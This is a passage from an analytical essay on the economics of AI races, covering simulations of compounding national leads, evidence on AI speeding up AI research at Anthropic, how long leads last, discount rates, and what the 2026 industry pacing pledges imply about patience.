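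Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. In about a fifth of all runs, the leader and follower converged. In the rest, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

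These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they should not be read as estimates of how likely dominance is. Sytsma let the direct effect of better AI on the leader's own progress vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value makes the lead widen. The lead was therefore set to widen from the start in five eighths of the draws, or roughly 2,500 runs. Of those, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The upper limit of 0.50 is based on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software would be unavailable to the follower.

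Even when a lead compounds, the largest gains come late. A shorter article on the same model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years when AI directly speeds its own improvement and 14.5 years when it does not. At a discount rate of 3%, income ten years away is worth 74% of its face value, but at 20% it is worth only 16%. An impatient rival could therefore have little reason to race now, even if it expected to dominate eventually.

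A patient follower might want to act before a lead compounds, much as a declining state may want to fight before power shifts. In further simulations by Sytsma, the follower obstructs the leader once the leader's income is five times its own, for instance by restricting access to advanced hardware. Acting earlier generally worked better. The strongest package of measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without direct feedback, but in only 12% of those with it.

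### AI that speeds up AI research

In the simulations, whether leads grow depends largely on whether better AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them heavily in its AI research. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks investigating how this use affects the pace of research.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

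The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Since progress only doubled, either they overestimated the benefit or something else, such as computing power, limited what their extra productivity could achieve.

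In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements, though these may also become harder to find. They calculate that if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing, progress would keep accelerating only if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency sped up further gains by more than 1%.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable AI models are. To reach the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They add that this figure has been rising recently, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

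The same threshold helps determine whether a lead grows. If two labs have equal staff and computing power and learn nothing from each other, the lab with better algorithms pulls away above the threshold. Below it, that lab improves its algorithms more slowly in percentage terms than its rival, which gradually closes the gap. If the labs can imitate each other, the feedback must be even stronger for the leader to pull away. If the 9% estimate is right, a leader needs something besides its own algorithms to stay ahead, such as more money or hardware.

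METR's findings came two months after that estimate and suggest that the feedback is strengthening. They do not show that it has passed the threshold, because METR did not observe what would happen if Anthropic's computing power stopped growing. They also concern a single company, and speeding up widens a company's lead only if its rivals do not speed up too.

### How far ahead, and for how long

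Leads in AI look short when measured in time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. If leads last six to twelve months, cutting the discount rate from 6% to 3% raises their value by only 1.5% to 3%.

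But a lab with a short lead can stay ahead for a long time. It might stay four months ahead for ten years by replacing each model before its rival catches up. As in the struggle for office, the value of the prize depends on how much winning now improves the chance of winning again. If leading one generation of models raises a lab's chance of leading the next from 25% to 75%, persistence (ρ) is 0.5. The table assumes that a new generation arrives every four months.

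| Persistence per generation (ρ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of the advantage | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 17 years | permanent |
| Rise in the prize when r falls from 6% to 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 33% | 100% |

A company can stay at the top for a long time even if persistence is low. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. They may dominate because they have more money and better researchers, in which case they might win later rounds even after losing one. Winning any single round would then be worth less than it appears from their record.

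Faster research can increase a leader's advantage without making it last longer. If a follower always reaches the leader's level four months later, doubling the pace of progress doubles the capability gap but leaves the lead at four months. The larger advantage during those months gives both impatient and patient labs more reason to race.

Public rankings may also misstate who is ahead. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when METR's data include the company's unreleased models. The gap between labs may therefore be larger or smaller than it appears from their products. Such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

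Rivals may also race for a lasting lead even if they think it is unlikely. Suppose that a lead normally lasts four months but has a small chance of lasting fifty years on average, perhaps because the winner's AI starts to build its own successors. At a discount rate of 6%, the longer lead is worth about 38 times as much as the shorter one. Halving the discount rate raises the expected prize by 17% if the longer lead has a 1% chance, and by 40% if it has a 5% chance. The contestants' beliefs about a rare outcome can therefore matter more than how long past leads have lasted.

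### What the winner wins

A lead on benchmarks need not bring a lead in income. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might improve quickly at narrow capabilities without improving much at broad ones. Sytsma similarly separates the quality of a country's AI from how widely the country uses it, so a follower could match the leader's models and still fall behind because it deploys them slowly or lacks the hardware to run them.

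For companies, the market does not yet look winner-take-all, since several labs sell competing models. Suppose two firms split a market 60–40 and have the same profit margin. Coming first instead of second is then worth a fifth of the market's total profit. Under the ratio rule, each firm would spend a fifth as much on the contest as it would if the winner took everything.

A rapidly growing market can make this smaller prize more sensitive to patience. If the split stays at 60–40 while the market grows, the difference between first and second place grows at the same rate, which raises g. This has the same effect on the value of the prize as a compounding lead, even though the lead does not cause the growth.

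Neither kind of lead is the same as military power. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance, since that would depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries. A much poorer state might still have enough weapons to deter an attack. The leader would then still have to pay for defense, and the argument that patient rivals fight to end the cost of armed peace would not apply.

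Some politicians nevertheless describe the race as winner-take-all. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This claim is about how large and lasting the prize is and has little to do with patience. Even a government that discounted the future heavily might race if it believed the claim.

### How patient the contestants are

None of these studies measures how patience affects racing in AI. Sytsma holds savings rates fixed, Cunningham and colleagues model technology instead of rivals' decisions, and METR studied how quickly one company was improving. There is only indirect evidence on how far ahead investors, companies and governments look.

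Investors who plan to sell their shares soon can still care about distant profits, because those profits affect what the next buyer will pay. On 30 November 2026, the same month Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

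The price change provides almost no evidence about investors' discount rates, or about how much a lost six weeks matters to them. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, which warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". An index provider was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Companies that expect to fail if they fall behind may race hard without being patient. Suppose that the leader in a market earns 10 a year forever and the follower earns 6. At a discount rate of 10%, winning is worth 40 more than losing. If the follower would instead go bankrupt at once, the difference rises to 100. It would also rise to 100 if the follower still earned 6 but the discount rate fell to 4%, so we cannot tell from a company's spending alone whether it is patient or afraid of failing. A risk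 of bankruptcy that does not depend on the race makes winning worth less, because it adds to the discount rate.

Electoral terms may shorten politicians' horizons. A US president serves for four years and can win only two terms. To a leader who has two years left in office and cares only about that time, a four-month lead keeps almost all of its value, but a fifty-year lead is worth only about a tenth of what it would be to someone with no such limit and a discount rate of 3%. The same leader would ignore a disaster that struck after they left office. A short term can therefore weaken the incentives both to race for a lasting lead and to prevent a later catastrophe. Many politicians also care about their party, their country or their reputation, so the length of a term is only a rough guide to their patience.

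### What the pledges of 2026 imply

Public proposals to slow AI development suggest how their supporters value time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that "even an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Whether this reduction is worth the wait depends on the discount rate. Suppose that launching a very powerful system now has an 80% chance of being safe, that a disaster would destroy all the benefits, and that the only drawback of waiting is that the benefits come later. At an annual discount rate of 5%, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of safety to at least 88%. At 20%, the same delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the danger entirely.

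Amodei's argument therefore fits a fairly patient decision maker, but it concerns a delay that rivals would share. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, and that Amodei set the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Supporting a slowdown on these terms shows that someone values extra time, but it doesn't show how much of a lead they would give up for it.

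The steps Anthropic has taken alone are more informative. In November it adopted a rule of waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The difference fits Gan's model, in which labs would accept much longer delays together than alone, but does not confirm it, because Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

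A waiting period could reduce the prize as well as delay it. Suppose each generation of models takes four months to develop and all progress comes from using the previous generation in research. A 14-day wait would then slow the growth of a compounding lead by about a tenth, and a 90-day wait by about two fifths. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

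The six-week training delay appears to be a larger sacrifice. It is about a third of a four-month lead, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race this close. He has also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If his account is right, these are large sacrifices. But Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify when the next training run would have started, and that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime.

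Outside checks could make such promises more credible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, advocated similar steps across the industry. Such evaluators could make pacing easier, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but admitting them takes a company little time. Support for the accord is therefore weak evidence of how long a delay its signatories would accept.

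Companies may also need legal permission to slow down together. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety. Without them, companies might be unable to agree on a slower pace even if they all preferred one. Governments could also secretly violate agreements with each other, a problem Amodei says any deal with China must address.

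Critics disagree about whether the American lead is large enough to allow adequate caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that it allows reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, even a patient leader that used its whole lead to slow down could not make the risk very small on its own.
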